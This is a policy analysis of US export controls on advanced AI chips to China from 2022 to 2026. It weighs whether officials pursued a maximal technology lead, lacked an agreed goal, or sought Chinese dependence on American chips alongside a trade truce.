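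By late 2024, the main worry was what China could make for itself. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS linked Beijing's pursuit of an "independent and controllable" chip industry to its goal of a world-class military by 2049. China had responded to earlier restrictions by funding its own equipment makers and building more factories, so BIS extended its controls over foreign-made equipment that depended on American technology. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory. Without this fast memory to supply it with data, a Chinese-designed AI processor would sit idle much of the time.

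Two more gaps remained in January 2025. Huawei had used other design companies as fronts to get TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make its AI chips, according to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. BIS responded with new checks for chip factories and packaging companies. Chinese companies could also use data centres in third countries. BIS tried to close this gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups.

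| Group | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 close partners | No licence needed |
| Second | Most other countries | Presumption of approval for vetted data centres; limits on the total computing power each company could place in each country |
| Third | China, Russia, North Korea | Presumption of denial |

The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS also meant to restrict Chinese use of cloud services and access to the weights of the most advanced closed American models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. BIS set the threshold for restricting weights at more than 10^26 training operations.

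This was the furthest anyone took the aim of keeping the largest possible lead. BIS was now prepared to ration chips to friendly countries to keep computing power from China.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally replace it, and in 2026 McGuire described it as technically still on the books. BIS had folded its earlier restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the rule, so when enforcement stopped, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwell chips. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

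### The same tools under three administrations

Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, offers the clearest outside support for the view. In *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), she argues that you cannot infer a government's strategy from the tools it uses. The first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all restricted exports, listed foreign companies and screened investments, but she thinks they had different goals.

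In Bauerle Danzman's account, Trump's first administration used other countries' dependence on American technology as a weapon but stayed largely within the existing rules of world trade. Its 2018 reforms of export control and investment law applied generally, and it justified even its move against Huawei as a security exception within an open system. Biden's administration, she says, wanted technological supremacy and clearly stated its objective, the largest possible lead in critical technologies. She says it also put its policies through a full review by the departments and wrote exact technical limits that companies and allies could plan around.

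She sees no comparable aim in Trump's second administration. She first called its approach "expansionary mercantilism", the use of trade to dominate other states, but now thinks deal-making explains more.

The former officials put more weight on continuity. Chhabra credits Matt Pottinger, who worked on China policy in Trump's first White House, with starting the effort. McGuire says the 2022 controls grew out of a legal tool from 2020, when Trump's officials used TSMC's dependence on American technology to cut off Huawei. Biden's officials applied the same tool to all of China and to certain kinds of chips.

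These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the method carried over from Trump to Biden while the aim became broader and more explicit. If Bauerle Danzman is right, though, the strategy was specific to one administration, and the next could drop it without repealing a law.

### The case for keeping the aim

David Feith, who later held Chhabra's post as senior director for technology on the National Security Council, still wants the lead to guide policy. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trailed Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

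The gap in quantity is even wider. Feith cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Huawei's output would be between 0.9 and 2.3 per cent of the American total. McGuire, who says he made the most generous assumptions he could, put Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's production.

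Individual sales look much larger against those figures. If a B300 is worth about 2.3 H100s, as the similar B200 is, Huawei would make the equivalent of 140,000 to 370,000 H100s in the year. The hypothetical order for 100,000 H200s would then equal 27 to 71 per cent of that output.

Feith and McGuire are both advocates. Feith was asking Congress for stricter laws, and McGuire helped run the policy. Their accounts are also not independent, because Feith took his figures on chip quality from the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works. Even so, the estimates would have to be very wrong for Huawei to be close to Nvidia.

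A large gap does not prove that the controls caused it. Chhabra asks where China would be if it had the chips as well as its engineers and energy supply. Nobody can observe that, but leaders of Chinese AI companies have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back, and they have no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Feith responds to the objection that controls push China to build its own industry by arguing that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US controls on them. His examples show that Beijing did not need controls to motivate it, though controls may still add to its motivation.

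Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, had supported the controls in 2022, but he told McGuire he thought Chinese models were now only three to six months behind American ones and that a country could close that gap by applying AI faster. McGuire answered that the controls constrain China more as frontier models need more chips, and that faster adoption could not overcome a lead of 18 to 24 months. He conceded that Chinese developers can catch up partly by training on the answers of American models. The lead in chips that Sullivan had spoken of has grown, but if the purpose was a lead in AI, the results so far are much less impressive.

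### A yard that kept growing

The record does not seem to fit a policy meant to keep the yard small. In little over two years, BIS extended its controls from chips and equipment bound for China to memory, foreign factories, data centres on several continents and the weights of AI models. Bauerle Danzman counts over 100 more BIS rules under Biden than under Trump's first administration. The Congressional Research Service cites *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence*, an analysis of the 2023 rules.

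A member of Congress passed on a complaint that the first rule was overly broad and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible and said it was replacing one catch-all category with a list of specific items. In 2024 it added that carefully targeted controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones, so a longer rule could be a sign of restraint. In October 2024, according to WebJosh, Sullivan was still defending "principled controls on key national security technologies" as rare exceptions to open trade.

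This defence has some merit. Almost everything BIS added to the controls covered another route to the same computing power, and most trade with China remained unrestricted. The defence is much weaker for the Diffusion Rule, which put most of the world's countries under a licensing system. Sullivan's two formulas also conflict. A "small yard" implies a limit on controls, while seeking the largest possible lead always gives officials a reason to close another gap. The growth of the controls therefore fits poorly with the "small yard" slogan, but it is fairly good evidence that officials were pursuing the largest possible lead.

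### Slow enforcement and open gaps

The second objection is that officials who wanted the largest possible lead would have moved faster. BIS's first rule left a gap that let Nvidia sell the H800, and BIS took a year to close it. BIS kept AMEC, a leading Chinese equipment maker, on a list of pre-approved buyers until December 2024, and by September 2025 it still had not listed Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's work on high-bandwidth memory, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they could not buy. In 2026 McGuire said that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on American cloud services without breaking the law.

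Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had also brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total computing power and well above what Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

Chhabra accepts that his team could have done more, and faster. He attributes the pace to a process meant to weigh industry's interests against security. But BIS did give short notice for the 2022 rule, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. McGuire admits the gaps but says they do not undermine the logic of the policy. Feith goes further and treats the smuggling as proof that the controls are having an effect.

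Feith's argument is only half right. Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can legally get, but every smuggled chip also narrows the lead the controls exist to protect. McGuire's reply is better. Governments often carry out real strategies badly, and Biden's officials usually closed gaps once they found them, even if it took a year or more.

The H20 is the hardest case for McGuire's view. Nvidia announced the chip in November 2023, and the Biden administration never restricted it. McGuire calls this an oversight, which is believable at first because BIS's limit was based on processing power and the H20's strength was its memory. But in December 2024 BIS explained at length why high-bandwidth memory was vital to advanced AI and stopped China from buying it separately, while Nvidia could still ship the same kind of memory to China inside an H20.

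## The view that the controls never had an agreed goal

McGuire called the H20 an oversight, but a month after Nvidia announced the chip, the Biden administration was in talks with the company about what it could sell to China. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", according to Reuters' *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China*. She reasoned that most AI chips would have commercial uses, and she wanted to withhold only the most powerful ones, which China could use to train frontier models, the most advanced AI models. BIS is part of her department, and someone trying to keep the largest possible lead is unlikely to have said that Nvidia *should* sell.

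Remarks like hers support a more sceptical view, that officials agreed on restricting China without agreeing why. The hypothetical order for 100,000 H200s suggests how such an agreement could last. The official who wanted to keep chips from the army and the official who wanted the largest lead both had grounds to refuse it. As long as most decisions were like that, nobody had to settle which of them was right.

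### Four reasons and four tests

Helen Toner said in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that there had been very little clarity or agreement about the goal of the controls or how they would achieve it. Toner is the interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University whose work informed the controls.

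She gave two causes. AI is a complicated technology with many uses, so people can worry about it for many reasons. Hostility to China was also one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a proposal that would hurt China could win support before anyone had explained how to tell whether it was working.

Her main evidence is that the stated reason kept changing. At first, officials cited military uses and human rights abuses, as in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release for the October 2022 rule. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said there that his "north star" was to keep technology with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services. McGuire, who served in the same administration, later used the same phrase for a quite different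 aim, the largest possible lead.

Toner thinks military and police uses are weak reasons to restrict large data-centre chips. A drone carries a much smaller chip, and the police do not need a giant cluster of processors to recognise faces or voices. The controls make more sense to her as a way to stop China from building very advanced AI, which requires many of the best chips. Officials' explanations moved in that direction. By 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was defining victory over China as a larger share of the chip market.

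Each reason implies a different test of success.

| Reason for the controls | Sign that they are working | What a halt in Nvidia's sales to China would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | China's forces lack computing power they need | Little, unless the army was getting these chips |
| Human rights abuses | The police have weaker surveillance systems | Little, if lesser chips are good enough |
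| Advanced AI | Chinese developers fall further behind | Success |
| Market share | Chinese companies keep buying American chips | Failure |

Nvidia's shipments to China stopped, as the company told investors in November 2026. One official could judge the policy a success on that news, and another could judge it a failure.

Companies had noticed the problem much earlier. Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reported Raimondo's warning on 2 December 2023, nine days before she said that Nvidia should sell chips to China. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* described confusion in the industry after she said that the aim was to stop China from developing frontier models. A year later, according to Asia Times, she called the controls "speed bumps" and said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". A company designing its next chip for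 China could not have worked out from these statements what would stay legal, though they can be reconciled. She may have meant only the most powerful chips in her first warning, and slowing China down is still useful if the US plans to move faster.

### The clearer logic of equipment controls

Toner finds the controls on chipmaking equipment much easier to defend. She judges a restriction by asking what the buyer will do without the item. A country that cannot buy American light bulbs will buy them elsewhere, so a ban would achieve nothing. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and most makers of chip design software are American. Without these machines and software, China would struggle to build its own chip industry and would stay dependent on American chips. CSET identified these chokepoints in 2019, so Toner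 is partly defending her own centre's work.

Her colleagues Tim Hwang and Emily Weinstein tested a similar idea on another technology in CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* (2022). They first separated aims that people tend to lump together: protecting American industries, depending less on Chinese supplies, and closing routes, such as telephone networks, through which China could compromise American security. They studied a narrower aim, stopping a rival from catching up in an important technology.

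Hwang and Weinstein looked at decades of American controls on satellite technology. The controls held rivals back, especially while production was concentrated in a few places, but they seldom stopped a rival and became much less effective as the technology spread. Hwang and Weinstein concluded that a determined rival will eventually get what it wants, but that controls can affect when. Their finding supports Toner on chipmaking equipment, because that industry has unusually few suppliers. It also means that a goal for the chip controls has to include a period of time.

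Toner does not address a difficulty with her argument, which is that dependence gives Washington leverage only if China can buy something that Washington could later withhold. Three months after the chip controls began, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a commentary against them, arguing that cutting China off gave up long-term leverage and hastened its drive to make its own chips (CNAS 2023). BIS had restricted chips and equipment in the same rule. The two controls reinforce each other if the goal is the largest possible lead, but if the goal is to keep China dependent, the chip controls waste much of what the equipment controls achieve.

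### A list of aims

If controls can only delay China, officials need a plan for using the time gained. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposed one in *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022), six months before the first AI chip rule. He wanted Washington to put most of its effort into American research, education and supply chains. Because these investments pay off slowly, he would use restrictions to delay China where it seemed close to a unique, lasting and strategically important advantage.

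By that standard, a ban on Nvidia's best chips is hard to justify, because China was nowhere near leading the world in AI chips. But Bateman counted semiconductors among the few most strategically important technologies, so he might have accepted part of the October 2022 rule.

He found nine reasons behind the existing technology restrictions. Five concerned security: keeping a military edge, limiting espionage, preventing sabotage, limiting influence operations and refusing to support repression. Two were economic: countering unfair practices and leading in strategic industries. The other two were gaining leverage over Beijing and influencing opinion at home. Trump, for instance, had treated measures against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE as leverage in trade talks that won concessions on farming and finance.

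Bateman argued that a long list of aims is not a strategy and can even get in the way of one. Many of the aims were vague, with no obvious stopping point, and they could conflict. For example, barring Chinese graduate students reduces the illicit transfer of technology but also deprives American laboratories of skilled people. He also asked whether Washington wanted to maximise its own technological leadership or minimise China's, which are different goals. He thought the most important thing missing was a "theory of success", a realistic account of which restrictions would achieve what.

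He sorted the people in this debate into three rough camps. Restrictionists thought technology ties mostly helped Beijing and wanted to cut them drastically. Cooperationists, who included many businesses and some progressives, thought the ties mostly helped the United States and that Washington exaggerated the threats. Centrists such as Bateman wanted a few carefully chosen controls, agreed with allies, and far more investment at home.

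Bateman classed Pottinger, whom Chhabra credits with starting the effort, as a restrictionist, and treated "small yard, high fence" as a centrist slogan. Sullivan used that slogan but also wanted the largest possible lead, which sounds much more restrictionist. Combining the two may have helped him keep the support of both camps, but it left them free to disagree about where the controls should end.

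Engelke and Weinstein (2022) reduced Washington's choice to two goals in *A coherent framework for technological competition with China*, a memo that followed an Atlantic Council workshop. Washington could defend fair international rules and trust its companies to win under them, or it could seek technological primacy by any means that worked. They found "much activity without a clear direction" and pointed out that no part of the government had the authority to write a long-term strategy for technology competition.

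Both works predate Sullivan's September 2022 speech, in which he chose primacy fairly plainly. They are good evidence that the government had no agreed goal in mid-2022, but they cannot show that it still lacked one in October.

### Cap, slow or shape

Similar complaints in 2026 are harder to dismiss on grounds of timing. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, asked whether Washington wanted to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. If officials want a cap, they have to choose a level of computing power that China may not exceed. If they want to slow China down, they can accept that it will eventually reach any given level and measure the delay in years. If they only want to shape its progress, they might let China buy many chips,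 provided that they can influence whose chips it uses and who has access to them.

The conditions that BIS set for H200 sales in January 2026 could serve any of these aims. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, a limit that rises whenever Americans buy more. Exporters must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders. They must also identify the users, including anyone who would use the chips remotely, which would help keep the chips from the Chinese military. The chips must pass through an American laboratory on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25 per cent tariff.

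An official could apply all of these conditions, each sensible enough by itself, and still not know how many H200s would be too many. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy almost a million, more than twice as many as the comparable chips its own factories would make that year. They concluded that the sales would help Chinese developers in the short term but would not achieve the apparent long-term goal, because Beijing was still pushing its companies to use Chinese chips.

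Agreeing that the controls are about advanced AI would still leave open how to measure their success. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas thought advanced AI had always been their purpose and proposed measuring success by computing power. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors and China 4.6 million. Despite that large lead, he thought the outcome depended on whether China could gather enough chips in one place for a single company to match the best American models. The largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips, and he believed China could already build one that size.

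The controls were therefore succeeding when measured by the national total but failing when measured by the size of the largest cluster. Harithas expected the two measures to converge by 2030, when training one frontier model might take millions of chips. Until then, officials would have to choose between them. He warned that agreeing to restrict China was not enough without a defined measure of success.

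Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, said in *Assessing the US-China Tech Competition*, a 2026 US-China Business Council interview, that Washington appeared to lack a "shared understanding" of where American interests lie. Trump was negotiating directly with China's leaders, but she could not tell whether he wanted to open the Chinese market or constrict China's technology. As a result, she said, the government only partly adopts policies, or the administration does not fully carry out laws that Congress passes.

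The Council represents American companies that do business with China, and they have an interest in predictable rules. Eoyang mostly criticizes Trump's second administration. She praises how the Biden administration worked with allies on export controls, so her account does not support the claim that there was *never* an agreed goal.

### Several reasons can serve one aim

Toner's argument is weakest where it infers from the changing reasons for the controls that they had no agreed goal. A government can have several good reasons for a policy without stating them all at once. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already named AI as a means to some of the military and surveillance uses it listed. Other uses on the list, such as modelling nuclear explosions, require a supercomputer. Restricting large chips therefore fits the military reason better than Toner's drone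 example suggests, though Chhabra conceded that weapons design needs relatively few of them.

Officials also have a legal reason to cite military concerns, because a benefit to another country's military is one of the grounds on which Congress lets them restrict exports. Even an official who mainly wanted a lead in AI would have been wise to write a military justification. Official explanations are therefore poor evidence for any view of what officials wanted.

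The reasons also overlapped more than Toner's sequence implies. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023) still gave China's military modernisation as the main reason. The CSET research and the CNAS commentary show that the idea of keeping China dependent on American chips was circulating years before Sacks took it up. This overlap weakens the claim that one reason replaced another, but it does not support the view that there was a single goal, because officials and their advisers had all of these reasons to choose from throughout.

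### Learning or confusion

Changes in AI may also explain why officials' reasons for the controls expanded beyond missiles. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule. By October 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), BIS was asking for public comments on the use of cloud computing to develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

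Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites an article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman said that many decisions about chip exports depend on how soon one expects superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Eoyang made a related point. If the leading country will soon reach a "takeoff" after which nobody can catch it, holding China back for a few years might be worth the drawbacks. If the competition simply continues, how widely each country uses AI matters more, and pushing China to build its own chip industry could be a serious mistake. Toner doubts that the race has a finish line. An official whose forecast changed could therefore have good reason to change sides on chip sales.

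People who have learned something can usually say what it was. They will also revise the rules they wrote under the old belief, and colleagues who have seen the same evidence will tend to change their minds too. People who are only confused keep using the old reason alongside the new one and pick whichever suits each decision.

The move from military uses to advanced AI looks mostly like learning. Everyone could see a new fact, and BIS rewrote its limits within a year, citing advanced models. McGuire says his colleagues had been betting on such models even earlier, in which case they needed to learn very little. But Estevez and Raimondo described the purpose differently from Sullivan, and BIS explained why the H20's memory mattered but left the chip unrestricted. Toner's claim therefore seems too strong for Sullivan's own staff, who knew what they wanted, but roughly right for the government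 as a whole.

The move to market share looks much less like learning, because it came with a new administration and not with a discovery that computing power mattered less than people had thought. The administration also did not act consistently on the belief that computing power mattered less. Its November 2026 rule restricted remote access and required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there, Morrison Foerster reported. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was committed to spreading American technology abroad while keeping sensitive technology from being exploited. A defender of the administration could reply that these aims are compatible, since a government can sell some chips and guard others. That would be a strategy if officials had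 a consistent reason for choosing to sell the H200.

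## The view that selling chips and keeping the trade truce is the strategy

Two Trump officials gave strategic reasons for selling chips to China on 15 July 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that China could build its own chips, so the United States wanted to stay one step ahead and have the Chinese "keep buying our chips". He hoped Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", the chips and software that AI runs on, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the sales would help American companies compete abroad and stop Huawei from taking more of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

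People who take these statements at face value think the second Trump administration replaced one strategy with another. They say it wants to keep Chinese customers on American chips and make the trade truce with Beijing last, rather than seek the largest possible lead.

### How selling chips could hold China back

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case for selling. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) relies heavily on an argument about software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, which works with the most popular AI programming tools. Huawei's chips use a different platform, CANN, and moving a project between the two platforms can cause expensive delays. Those delays discourage Chinese companies from leaving Nvidia as long as they can always buy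 its chips, and would equally discourage them from returning after a switch to Huawei.

A bigger market also lowers the cost per chip and pays for the next design, because designing a chip costs a great deal before the first sale. When Nvidia wins a Chinese order that would have gone to Huawei, it gains research money that Huawei loses. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues only that the United States can delay China's progress, and ITIF does not expect chip sales to keep China dependent forever.

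Nvidia agrees, and has a financial interest in doing so. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, had put the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025. TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports that after the H200 decision, Nvidia blamed "three years of overbroad export controls" for strengthening foreign competitors. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang as saying in an April 2026 interview that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country".

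A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* pointed out that people who want to restrict chip sales and people who want to allow them agree that American influence and strength relative to China are at stake. They disagree about the facts, specifically whether Beijing would let its companies become dependent on American chips and whether Washington could ever use that dependence.

### The AI Action Plan

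Eight days after the two interviews, the administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommended exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that these countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States did not meet their demand for AI. It told the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for complete export packages. CNAS (2025) called the new approach a strategic shift from restricting American technology to promoting it.

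Later in the same chapter, the administration described denying advanced computing power to "foreign adversaries" as a matter of national security. It wanted to explore using location features in chips to check that none were in countries of concern. It also recommended new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, many of which the United States and its allies did not control. It proposed tariffs and other penalties to stop allies from supplying what American companies could not.

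These passages are compatible if the United States sells chips to its allies and denies them to its adversaries. Biden's officials could have accepted that policy, though they would have limited sales to allies more strictly. The passage on denial does not name China, but it is hard to think who else the administration had in mind. Yet nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia had announced that the administration would license H20 sales to China. The plan applied Lutnick's argument about dependence only to allies, who might otherwise come to rely on Chinese technology. It is therefore good evidence that the administration wanted American chips to dominate the world market, but poor evidence that it had decided to sell them to China.

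### From fourth best to second best

When BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia was left with billions of dollars' worth of chips designed for China. Huang reportedly raised the matter with Trump and Lutnick in July, and within days Nvidia was assured that it would get licences. BIS started issuing them in August, after the company agreed to give the government a share of the revenue. Lutnick reassured critics that China would not get America's best, second-best or even third-best chip.

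That limit lasted less than five months. On 8 December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip from Nvidia's second-best generation, after Blackwell. According to TTNews, the justifications were that the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips and that officials believed Huawei already offered comparably powerful systems, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of weaker processors. Some officials also saw the H200 as a compromise, because Nvidia had been asking to sell a version of Blackwell.

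The comparison with Huawei fits Lutnick's idea of staying one step ahead and has some merit. ITIF noted that Huawei planned a system of 8,192 chips for 2026 with 6.7 times the processing power of the Nvidia system due that year. But Sam Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) cites reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest chips that year, with less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors would produce. Those chips would be enough for about 91 of the large systems if Huawei used them for nothing else.

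In a letter to Lutnick in August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had already proposed a way to deal with this. The committee wanted to sell China only chips slightly better than the best that China could make in commercially relevant quantities, rather than tie sales to America's own range of chips, as "fourth best" does. It also wanted to keep China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The committee, too, wanted China to depend on American chips, but its cap gave officials a number at which to stop selling. The administration never adopted the formula, which would probably have ruled out the H200 if McGuire was right that Huawei would have nothing as good for at least two years.

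### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned Trump's announcement into policy with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved license applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the chip scores below 21,000 on total processing performance and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second to and from memory. The H200 falls within both limits, but Blackwell chips remain ineligible for case-by-case review.

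BIS attached conditions on volume, American supply, customers and testing. It capped sales of each model at half of what American customers have received, so China's allowance of H200s stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. The sales must also not take factory capacity from chips for American users. That may constrain Nvidia very little, since Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the H200 and Nvidia's next generation use different production processes and memory. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep military users out, but BIS depends heavily on what a Chinese cloud company chooses to tell the exporter about its clients. The testing laboratory must be American and have no stake in the sale, but it need only test a sample of each batch.

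Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that Trump's 25 per cent import duty applies to chips that pass through the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that do not pass through the country, and for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese company could therefore hope to get H200s in Shanghai but not in Malaysia. This is odd if the goal is market share, since Nvidia would earn the money and Huawei would lose the order in either place.

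In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited American technological superiority and said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's in a way that would harm US security. By that standard any US lead is enough, whereas Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead. The explanation did not mention Huawei or Chinese dependence, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, came closer to Lutnick's reasoning in an agency press release, where he said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

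### Rare earths and the truce

Dependence cannot explain why the administration changed course in July 2025 rather than at another time. Lutnick gave another reason in the same CNBC interview, saying the H20 sales were linked to a deal on magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025). Manufacturers need rare earths, a group of metals, for the strong magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. China dominates the supply of rare earths and restricted their export in 2025.

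BIS introduced three restrictions that year and withdrew each of them within months.

| Restriction | Introduced | Withdrawn | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the H20 | April 2025 | BIS granted licences from August | Agreed a deal on rare earth magnets, by Lutnick's account |
| Licences for chip design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | Resumed licensing magnet exports |
| Affiliates Rule, on companies owned by listed firms | September 2025 | Suspended in November | Suspended or lifted many of its own trade restrictions |

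The last exchange was part of the truce that Trump and Xi approved in Busan, South Korea, in late October. ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2025), a newsletter from the Institute for China-America Studies, lists what each side did next. Within ten days, China suspended its retaliatory tariffs on many American farm products, lifted export bans on gallium, germanium and antimony, and took 25 American companies off its blacklists. The United States halved the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, paused new port fees on Chinese ships and suspended the Affiliates Rule. In early December, reports said Washington had also held back sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security and new export controls to avoid endangering the truce.

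This policy helped stabilise trade. China began issuing year-long licences for civilian rare earth exports, and its total exports of the metals rose 26.5 per cent in November. A car factory can stop within weeks without rare earth magnets, while a Chinese laboratory may need years to turn extra chips into a military advantage. A supporter could add that the truce gives the United States time to build its own rare earth industry. ICAS thinks both governments reason this way, and that Beijing is keeping chips and equipment flowing until it can make enough of its own. The truce would then favour whichever country used the time better.

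Critics question whether the truce is worth what Washington is conceding for it. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* argues that Xi got chip restrictions onto the negotiating table while keeping the option of bringing back the rare earth controls a year later. Burnham (2025) argues in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* that fear of trade disruption led Washington to offer the H200 for little in return. Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, calls the policy a "tech détente" that may give up a long-term advantage for short-term calm.

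The link between the truce and the H200 is weaker than Burnham's criticism implies. ICAS does not list the chip among the terms agreed at Busan, and Trump approved it more than a month later. However, Trump said Xi had responded positively, and Reuters described the arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing. Trump was not willing to trade everything, since he had decided before meeting Xi not to offer Blackwell chips. The evidence that officials made concessions to keep relations stable is much stronger for the software and the Affiliates Rule, where the dates match and each side gave something up.

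### What China has bought

Beijing's reaction to the H20 was a bad sign for the market-share aim. Chinese officials told large technology companies to stop ordering the chip, and some of the country's leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting, according to a Financial Times report cited in OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. ITIF notes that in September 2025 the government banned Chinese companies from buying Nvidia products. In December, TTNews wrote that China had "shunned" the H20.

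The H200 met similar resistance. On 12 December, four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the chip. He said that the administration had hoped to take market share from Huawei by selling older chips, but that Beijing had "figured that out". In January 2026, according to Howell, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s were "not permitted", even with an American licence.

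Beijing later relented a little. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers for training AI models. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had licensed by May. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running trained models.

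Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter equals only about 80,000 chips. According to two unnamed people, another 600,000 were in Hong Kong in early November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since that many chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

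Before Nvidia halted the sales, their pace in the October quarter was equivalent to $9.6 billion a year. That was close to the $10 billion that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had thought possible if Beijing accepted the chip.

The type of chip Beijing let in matters more for the market-share aim than the number. Washington's open offer let Beijing choose which part of its market to protect. Chinese companies could buy H200s for training, where Huawei has no good substitute, while Beijing steered inference towards Chinese chips. Huawei therefore lost few orders it could have filled, and China gained computing power it could not have made.

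Chinese companies themselves still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year before. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, the case for market share will look much stronger than it does based on the H200 alone. But Beijing has blocked popular Nvidia products before, so the orders may not be delivered.

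### Would Beijing have built its own chips anyway?

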